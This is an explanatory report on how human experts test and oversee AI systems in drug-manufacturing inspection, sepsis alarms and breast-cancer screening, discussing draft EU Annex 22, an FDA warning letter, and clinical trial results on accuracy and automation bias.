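For example, clause 9.2 suggests that a model with very low confidence in an answer might mark the case as "undecided". Suppose the camera sees 100 faulty vials, rejects 85, accepts 5 and leaves 10 undecided. The testers could report any of these figures for its sensitivity:

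- 94%, if they leave out the undecided vials (85 of 90).
- 93%, if inspectors examine the undecided vials and find eight of the ten faults.
- 85%, if they count the undecided vials as missed.

The second figure is right if inspectors examine every undecided vial, and the third is right if those vials continue down the line without inspection. The expert might therefore write, "Inspectors will examine all undecided vials during the test, under normal lighting and at normal speed, and we will count the faults they find." Writing this in advance prevents the company from choosing the most flattering figure afterwards.

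Companies also have to review which features of the data influenced the model's decisions. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision, might show that the model was responding to the printed batch number instead of the particle. Such a model could pass the test but fail on the next batch. The process expert is well placed to tell a relevant feature from an accidental one, though the draft does not assign them this review.

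### When an inspector makes the decision

The company could also have an inspector make the final decision, using the camera's output as advice. If it tests the camera less thoroughly for that reason, clause 3.3 requires it to include the inspector's responsibility in the description of the intended use. The company then has to monitor the inspector's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5 it also has to keep records, and for a critical process the inspector may need to check every output.

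In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes this as trading some testing of the model for more documentation of the human reviewer. Bhandari considers the documentation harder, because most teams have more experience testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

The expert might write, "The inspector examines every vial and may overrule the camera. Each month, every inspector will examine 50 vials with known faults, including 20 that the camera wrongly accepted." Those 20 would help reveal inspectors who simply copy the camera. If the camera found 90% of the faults in an ordinary selection of vials, an inspector who copied it would also score 90% there, but would find none of the faults in the 20.

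Drapeau similarly recommends testing whether reviewers can detect specific errors under realistic time pressure. On this view, a company should qualify a reviewer for one task on one version of one system, and reassess them when the task, version or system changes. Drapeau compares this to a routine check in sterile manufacturing, in which operators carry out the whole filling process with a test medium instead of the drug, and the operators and the process pass or fail together.

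Without such tests, the trade is risky. The meta-analyses described earlier found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone, so adding an inspector may not make up for a poorly tested camera. Someone who checks each output can also miss a pattern across them, as happened at the packaging site.

ISPE argues that a duty to review every output would discourage companies from using machine learning, and suggests automatic monitoring could alert experts to unusual results instead. Such monitoring might have exposed the packaging error sooner if someone had thought to compare the sites. The draft already requires companies to monitor the model's performance and changes in its inputs. But a camera that misses a single cracked vial may produce no unusual pattern, so monitoring cannot fully replace inspection.

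### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan company that made homeopathic products, used AI to supply regulatory knowledge it lacked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company in October 2025. The resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), has a separate passage on the inappropriate use of AI.

Purolea told investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents produced drug specifications, written procedures, and the master records that set out how to make and check each product. FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents adequately. The company had also distributed products without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields products of the required quality. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied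 that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

FDA does not attribute the company's other violations to AI:

- Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the building.
- The company did not test finished products for harmful microbes.
- It did not test its ingredients adequately, and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable.
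- Its quality staff did not make sure that someone reviewed batch records before products went on sale.
- It sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes.

The case is weak evidence about how much harm the AI did, because a company that tolerated insects and filth might have skipped process validation anyway. The letter also does not identify a specific error in the AI-written documents.

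*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, an attorney who thinks FDA objects to the missing review, not to drafting with AI. The letter supports this reading, because it lets Purolea use AI for such documents if it resumes production, as long as an authorised person from its quality unit reviews and clears the output.

Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, treats the case as an example of automation bias, arguing that people look less critically at a document that seems complete. That may have played a part, but Purolea said it did not know that process validation was required, so its own check would not have revealed the omission. Richardson's explanation, that nobody there knew enough to recognise bad advice, fits better.

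A signature from the quality unit would have solved this problem only if the person signing knew the rules. Missing requirements are particularly hard to spot when the reviewer starts from the AI's document, so a qualified reviewer would start from the regulations and check whether the document covers each one.

### Language models and the future of the draft

Draft Annex 22 would bar companies from using generative AI and large language models in critical applications. In those applications, it would allow only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. For other work, qualified staff would have to make sure that the output is suitable.

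However, repeatability is a poor guide to accuracy, because a camera can miss the same crack every time. A camera may also accept a vial on one pass and reject it on the next, because two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical. Engineers can make a language model largely repeatable too, by freezing it and having it always choose the most likely next word.

Drapeau points out that companies following GMP already manage human variability by training staff and monitoring their work, but considers other features of language models harder to manage. A company may not know what data a model was trained on, so it cannot prove that the test cases were not in that data. The supplier may change the model without the company noticing. The model may also give a wrong answer with high confidence and therefore not mark it as undecided.

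Companies could reduce some of these problems by testing a model on records written after its training ended and by running a fixed copy on their own computers. The newer records might still closely resemble older documents that the model had seen. Confident errors are harder to reduce, because someone who knows the subject still has to find them.

The consultation closed in October 2025, and EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments. According to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*, one major theme was that the rules should not ban particular technologies outright. ISPE wants companies to be allowed to use language models in critical applications if they can justify it through rigorous evaluation. It also objects that the draft divides all uses into critical and non-critical without explaining what "direct impact" means. IFPMA calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and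 notes that countries outside the EU may adopt it through PIC/S.

ISPE asked regulators to clarify who counts as a subject-matter expert, since the draft requires only "adequate qualifications" of everyone involved. Many commenters also wanted a section on training data. The draft has detailed rules for the test set but no equivalent for the training set, and it does not make the process expert responsible for choosing the training data. This gap is significant because an expert who first sees the data during testing can show that a type of fault is missing, but it may be too late to correct the problem easily.

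Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors group, said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafters would consider basing the rules on a model's effect on patients and products instead of on its type. EMA held a workshop on this in the summer of 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the workshop's questions, including how much human oversight companies would still need if they added guardrails (technical checks on what a model can do). Another question was whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards.

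A rule based on impact seems more sensible than one based on repeatability, but it would leave more to the expert's judgement. For a language model that drafts batch instructions, the expert would have to describe acceptable text and decide which errors matter, which is harder than listing the faults in a vial.

EMA first expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, list early 2027. The annex was still a draft in November 2026, and the wording of the expert's duties could still change.

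## Sepsis alarms: why local clinicians must test and watch a bought-in system

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves the chance of survival, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss some cases. Many hospitals therefore buy software meant to warn them sooner. The supplier has usually already chosen the training data and labels, so the hospital's clinicians have to test whether the system works on their own patients and keep checking that it still does.

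The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic health records sold by Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using information such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alarm.

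Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

### The Michigan evaluation

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They reviewed past records of about 38,500 adult stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because an alarm at that point is too late to be a warning.

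They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model ranked patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of the stays without sepsis unflagged (its specificity).

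Epic replied that the threshold was low. The company said it would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that every hospital has to tune the model before using it. Epic was right that the threshold is a local choice, but a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

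The company also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis but had not received antibiotics in time. An alarm is meant for such patients, since those already on treatment gain little from it. However, the model flagged about 7,000 stays to find them, or 38 for each patient who stood to benefit.

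### One correct alarm in eight

With the Michigan rates, 10,000 hospital stays would divide up like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 231 | 469 | 700 |
| No sepsis | 1,581 | 7,719 | 9,300 |
| Total | 1,812 | 8,188 | 10,000 |

Only 231 of the 1,812 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of sepsis from 7% to 13%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to 6%. Fierce Healthcare reports that 95% of patients without an alarm had no sepsis, but a hospital with no model could assume that nobody had sepsis and be right 93% of the time.

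If each check took ten minutes, clinicians would spend about 300 hours on these alarms, or 78 minutes for each case they found. That might be worthwhile for a disease that kills so many people. The harder problem is that staff can learn to ignore the alarms. A nurse has about a one-in-four chance of seeing ten false alarms in a row, and a doctor who dismissed every alarm unread would be right seven times out of eight. Karin Molander, an emergency physician, told Scientific American that many warning systems produce so many false alarms that "providers are turning off that alert without even acknowledging it".

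Counting one alarm per stay also overstates the model's accuracy, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's revised version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. When they counted each stay once, there were six false alarms for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, there were 24, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

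Hospitals often mute further alarms for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alarms that were closer to the onset of sepsis. Someone who knows how fast these patients deteriorate has to decide how long a mute can safely last.

### Deciding what counts as sepsis

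No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so developers have to define it from medical records. For its first model, Epic labelled cases using billing codes and set the onset as the time when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that hospitals and departments bill differently. Singh also points out that clinicians miss sepsis, so a model built this way learns to predict which cases they recognise and when.

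The same problem can enter through the inputs. Doctors order a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect a serious infection. If the score rises after the order, the model may be right, but it has only picked up the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults that tested for this by changing which scores counted:

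- With scores from the whole stay, the AUC was 0.87.
- With scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture, it was 0.53.

A data scientist can calculate all three figures, but it takes a clinician to explain that the last is the one that matters for an early warning, because a blood culture order means someone is already worried about the patient.

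The definition of sepsis also changes the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's revised model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England. They had trained the model on their own patients using the Sepsis-3 definition, and scored the same predictions against three definitions. The last two columns use thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

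| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Correct alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but more of its alarms were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more than twice as many cases. A supplier and a hospital can therefore report different figures that are both accurate if they define sepsis differently. Singh likewise said in 2021 that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

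Clinicians need to choose the definition of sepsis because the right one depends on what the alarm is for. A hospital that wants to improve its quality reports might use SEP-1. One that wants to treat patients sooner has to decide which patients would benefit from earlier treatment and how many hours of warning would make a difference.

Local clinicians also need to read some of the records behind the labels, because they can't detect missed cases of sepsis from the labels alone. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a patient dies of sepsis that nobody recognised, the label will be "no sepsis", and an alarm for that patient will count as false.

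Dutta and colleagues checked their labels against 35 randomly chosen records. Even if all 35 labels were right, as many as 8% of the full set could be wrong (at 95% confidence). Sepsis occurred in about 3% of visits, so 35 records drawn from all visits would contain only about one case. A more informative review would separately sample patients labelled as having sepsis and patients who died or went to intensive care without that label.

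### The revised model

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. It did better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

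It also seems to depend less on what doctors have already noticed. Wong and colleagues recalculated the AUC using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use to check for sepsis). The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found that, under Sepsis-3, leaving out scores that followed a blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but leaving out those that followed a lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

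The four health systems differed a great deal:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Correct alarms | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and MetroHealth would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a stay, which is more common at specialist centres such as Michigan's. The first version had a similar weakness. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did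 worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of the start of their assessment, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage, and the researchers excluded these patients. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Retuning the model would not help these patients, but faster blood counts might. The emergency department would know whether faster counts were possible.

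By August 2025, according to Epic's figures, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Do patients do better?

A mediocre model can still help if the hospital responds well to its alarms. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, tested Epic's original model in its emergency department by randomly showing the alarms for some patients and silencing them for others. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* reports that each alarm also sent a message to a pharmacist, who reviewed the patient's chart and talked with the doctor. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

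ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis included 285 patients with alarms and 313 without. Patients in the alarm group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over 28 days, they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that the difference in hospital deaths was not statistically significant.

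This does not contradict the Michigan evaluation, which tested the scores alone. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that studying the score in isolation does not reflect how hospitals would use it. But the trial tested the alarm and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The trial also analysed only patients with sepsis, so it cannot show how false alarms affected patients without it.

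A much larger trial gives some idea of the possible harms. Arabi and colleagues' SCREEN trial (2025), which Critical Care Reviews summarises, covered 60,055 admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alarm used a simple rule rather than a trained model, and went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state. The hospitals turned the alarm on in one group of wards at a time, in random order.

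The death rate was 3.2% with alarms and 3.1% without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with alarms. The adjustment was reasonable, since the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, but the benefit depends on the statistical model. Patients in the alarm group also had 20% higher adjusted odds of starting kidney replacement therapy and 30% higher adjusted odds of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger.

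Before-and-after studies have reported larger benefits, but they are easier to misread. In a study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alarms based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues, who cite the study, warn that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients, of whom 15 die. If it also starts diagnosing 20 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, its death rate falls from 15% to 12.5%, even though the number of deaths hasn't changed.

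In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live use, four of them on sepsis. Treatment generally became faster, but the evidence that fewer patients died was limited and came mostly from non-randomised studies. They conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alarm and how they respond as on the model's accuracy.

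### Setting up the watch

MetroHealth has published some details of how it tested and monitored the model. Slides from the Ohio Hospital Association (2021) list a committee that included the hospital's chief quality officer, its director of antibiotic stewardship (the careful use of antibiotics), pharmacists, emergency doctors and specialists in clinical computing. The committee first ran the model in the background and checked it against the hospital's own patients, and the randomised trial followed. When MetroHealth switched to the revised model in October 2023, it kept the original running silently so that researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

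A silent run gives the cleanest measurement a hospital will get, because no one has yet changed a patient's treatment in response to the score. Once the alarms are live, a committee like MetroHealth's could divide the work as follows:

| Measure | Possible cause of a change | Who could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 100 patients | A broken data feed, or a different mix of patients | Clinical computing staff |
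| Share of alarms that are correct | Drift, or a change in how doctors record sepsis | Emergency and ward doctors |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged before treatment | Slower blood tests, or doctors acting sooner | Emergency doctors |
| Time from alarm to antibiotics | Staff shortages, or fading trust in the alarms | Pharmacists and nurses |
| *C. difficile* infections and unneeded antibiotics | Too much treatment after false alarms | Antibiotic stewardship team |

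The first measure is available immediately, but the others take time because somebody must establish which patients had sepsis. Language models may help by reading the medical records. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which such a tool gave doctors rapid feedback on how well they had followed the SEP-1 treatment standard. According to Clinical Trials Arena, human reviewers agreed with the tool in 92% of cases. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but deaths did not change significantly, so a hospital should not treat compliance as a substitute for outcomes.

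### Reading the override rate

Hospitals can easily measure how often staff dismiss alarms, but this override rate doesn't show whether staff dismiss the right ones. Suppose 125 of 1,000 alarms are correct. A careful team accepts those 125 and dismisses the other 875, an override rate of 87.5%. A careless team that dismisses 875 alarms at random has the same rate, but it accepts only about 16 of the correct alarms and dismisses the other 109.

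An extreme override rate is more informative. If staff dismissed 950 of the 1,000 alarms, they must have dismissed at least 75 of the 125 correct ones. But in the Michigan evaluation, nearly four in five of the patients the model correctly flagged had received antibiotics in time anyway, so a doctor could fairly dismiss such an alarm as redundant. Reviewers therefore need to check a sample of dismissed alarms and find out what happened to the patients. They also need to look at patients who never set off an alarm, because override rates leave out every case the model missed.

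Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of the alarms from TREWS, a different sepsis system, whereas users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45%. Flagged patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours, but that may be partly because clinicians are more likely to confirm an alarm promptly on a well-staffed ward or when a patient's sepsis is obvious.

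### Detecting drift and deciding when to stop

Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week for 24 weeks and detected no drift. Their hospitals together had about 240 sepsis cases a week, enough for a meaningful weekly figure, but the two smallest had about four each. With four cases a week, a model with a true sensitivity of 60% will catch one or none in about 18% of weeks by chance. A small hospital would have to combine several months of data or pool its results with similar hospitals, and in the meantime rely on quicker signs such as a jump in the number of alarms.

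Live alarms can also change which patients are labelled as having sepsis. If a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics because of an alarm, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and a doubtful alarm counts as correct. But early treatment may also prevent organ damage, in which case the patient never meets the definition and a useful alarm counts as false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the revised model went live. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two effects could cancel out. Silencing alarms at random, as MetroHealth did, would avoid the problem, but it is harder to justify once staff depend on the system. For the same reason, the four health systems could not run both versions silently side by side.

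The hospital should retest the model after events such as a new version of the model, a change in laboratory equipment, a new cancer ward or a revised definition of sepsis, even if the figures look normal. For gradual change, it needs a limit agreed beforehand, like the pass marks in draft Annex 22. If it accepted the model on the basis that 20% of alarms would be correct, and it has 200 alarms a month, it should expect about 40 correct ones. If nothing had changed, it would see 28 or fewer in only about 2% of months. After one month that bad, the hospital could review the records and the data feeds, and after a second it could return the model to silent running until it passes again.

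Someone such as a clinical safety officer (a clinician responsible for the safety of health software) needs the authority to take that step. Staff also need to know the date in advance. After years of alarms, some may treat silence as a sign that a patient is well, and they will have to go back to looking for sepsis themselves.

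## Breast screening: radiologists who share the reading with AI

Unlike a sepsis alarm, which gives hospital staff extra work, AI can reduce the work of breast screening by picking out the X-rays that need two radiologists and leaving the rest to one. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared this arrangement with ordinary practice, so the evidence is stronger than for weld inspection or drug manufacturing.

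### Ordinary double reading

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms, usually taking two views of each breast. In most of Europe, two radiologists read every examination. A doctoral thesis by Gommers (2026), *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, describes the Dutch process. Each radiologist decides separately whether to recall the woman to a hospital for more tests. If they disagree, one of them looks again and can ask a third radiologist to decide.

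The Dutch programme screened 874,391 women in 2024 and recalled 2.3% of them. About a third of the recalled women had cancer. But each year doctors find about 2,200 more breast cancers within two years of a clear result. These "interval cancers" tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Some grow after the X-ray or do not show up on it. Others are visible in hindsight, and Gommers cites estimates that radiologists missed between 14% and 35% of interval cancers.

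A second reader finds few extra cancers for the time spent. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 examinations for each extra cancer found, which takes about 45 hours at 50 examinations an hour. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

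### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. They used biopsy results to label the cancers, and also marked cancers that were visible on earlier X-rays but had been overlooked by radiologists.

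In the AI group, the reading went as follows:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the images without the marks before turning them on.
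4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the flagged women.

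About 92% of examinations had a single reader, because 7.2% scored 10 and the AI failed to score the remaining 0.7%, which went to ordinary double reading. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a reduction of 44.2%. An interim analysis had found almost the same reduction. The researchers did not measure the time saved, and some readings take longer than others.

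### What the trial showed

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures. The interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
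| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

The main question was whether removing most of the second readings would lead to many more interval cancers. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more than under ordinary reading. In this non-inferiority design, the new method passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that limit, even if the method is no better than the old one.

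The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the new method narrowly passed. The result supports the claim that a programme can drop most second readings without a large rise in interval cancers. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

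The 20% limit was a judgement. In a programme that screens a million women, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 350 extra. A country with plenty of radiologists might refuse that risk, while one with long delays might accept it.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came more from finding extra cancers at screening than from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and led to needless treatment.

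Some findings are reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not yet spread this way. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts that are most likely to be harmless. The next screening round should show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

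### A safety net in Germany

The German PRAIM study kept two radiologists for every examination and used AI partly as a check on their work. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

Vara's software tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag before they started reading. For the 1.5% that the AI rated most suspicious, they saw no tag at first. If they judged one of these examinations to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and they had to reconsider.

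| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists per examination | One for scores 1–9, two for score 10 | Two |
| Shown before reading | Risk score | "Normal" tag, if there is one |
| Shown after reading | Marks, for scores 8–10 | Alert, if the radiologist has cleared a highly suspicious examination |
| Final decision on recall | Radiologists | Radiologists |
| Change in cancers found | 29% more | 18% more, after adjustment |
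| Change in number of readings | 44% fewer | None |

The alert appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. They do not yet know how many cancers were in the 1,156 examinations where radiologists rejected the alert.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The AI group's detection rate was about 8% higher than the comparison group's before the correction and 17.6% higher after it. The corrected figure held up in several checks, but much of the reported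 benefit depends on the statistical model.

Overdiagnosis is also a bigger concern in PRAIM, where in situ cancers made up about 60% of the increase in detection, compared with 30% in MASAI. The two studies do not establish which division of labour is better, because they used different software in countries with different screening practices. German radiologists recalled nearly twice the share of women that Swedish radiologists did.

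### When the AI is wrong

Both studies measured average results over many women. Laboratory experiments can focus on the cases where the AI is wrong, and the results in those cases are much worse.

The best-known experiment is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, from 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale from no sign of cancer to strong signs of it. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

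| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong. These figures overstate the danger to patients, because not every wrong rating changes the decision on recall. A radiologist who chooses "benign" instead of "negative" is wrong by this measure but would not recall the woman either way.

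In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured readers' decisions directly. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 examinations without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. Without AI, the median reader found 71% of these, or about ten. With AI, the median fell to 39%, or between five and six. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second in these examinations when they used the AI.

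False warnings had a different effect. On 14 examinations where the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they worked alone. Only two did after the AI marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35 or less out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

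Automation bias may not explain all of this. Readers always worked without AI first, and in the second round, with AI, they recalled fewer women both when the AI had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. They could have become more reluctant to recall anyone. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern, in which AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. Having half of the readers work with AI first would help separate the two explanations.

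Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, they followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

### Protecting the radiologist's judgement

One remedy is for radiologists to read the mammograms before seeing the AI's answer, so they can form an independent opinion. Both MASAI and PRAIM required this order for the AI's marks or alerts, but neither study compared it with showing everything at once, so neither shows how much the order helped.

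The protection was also incomplete, because radiologists saw MASAI's risk score and PRAIM's "normal" tag before they began. In MASAI this was deliberate, as Lång and colleagues expected a high score to make radiologists more alert and a low one to make them less inclined to recall healthy women. But if the AI scored a faint cancer too low, the score could also lead a radiologist to dismiss it. PRAIM's alert avoids this risk because it can only add suspicion to an examination the radiologist has already cleared.

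Another possible remedy is to tell radiologists where an opinion came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the findings of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI. Telling them the source raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

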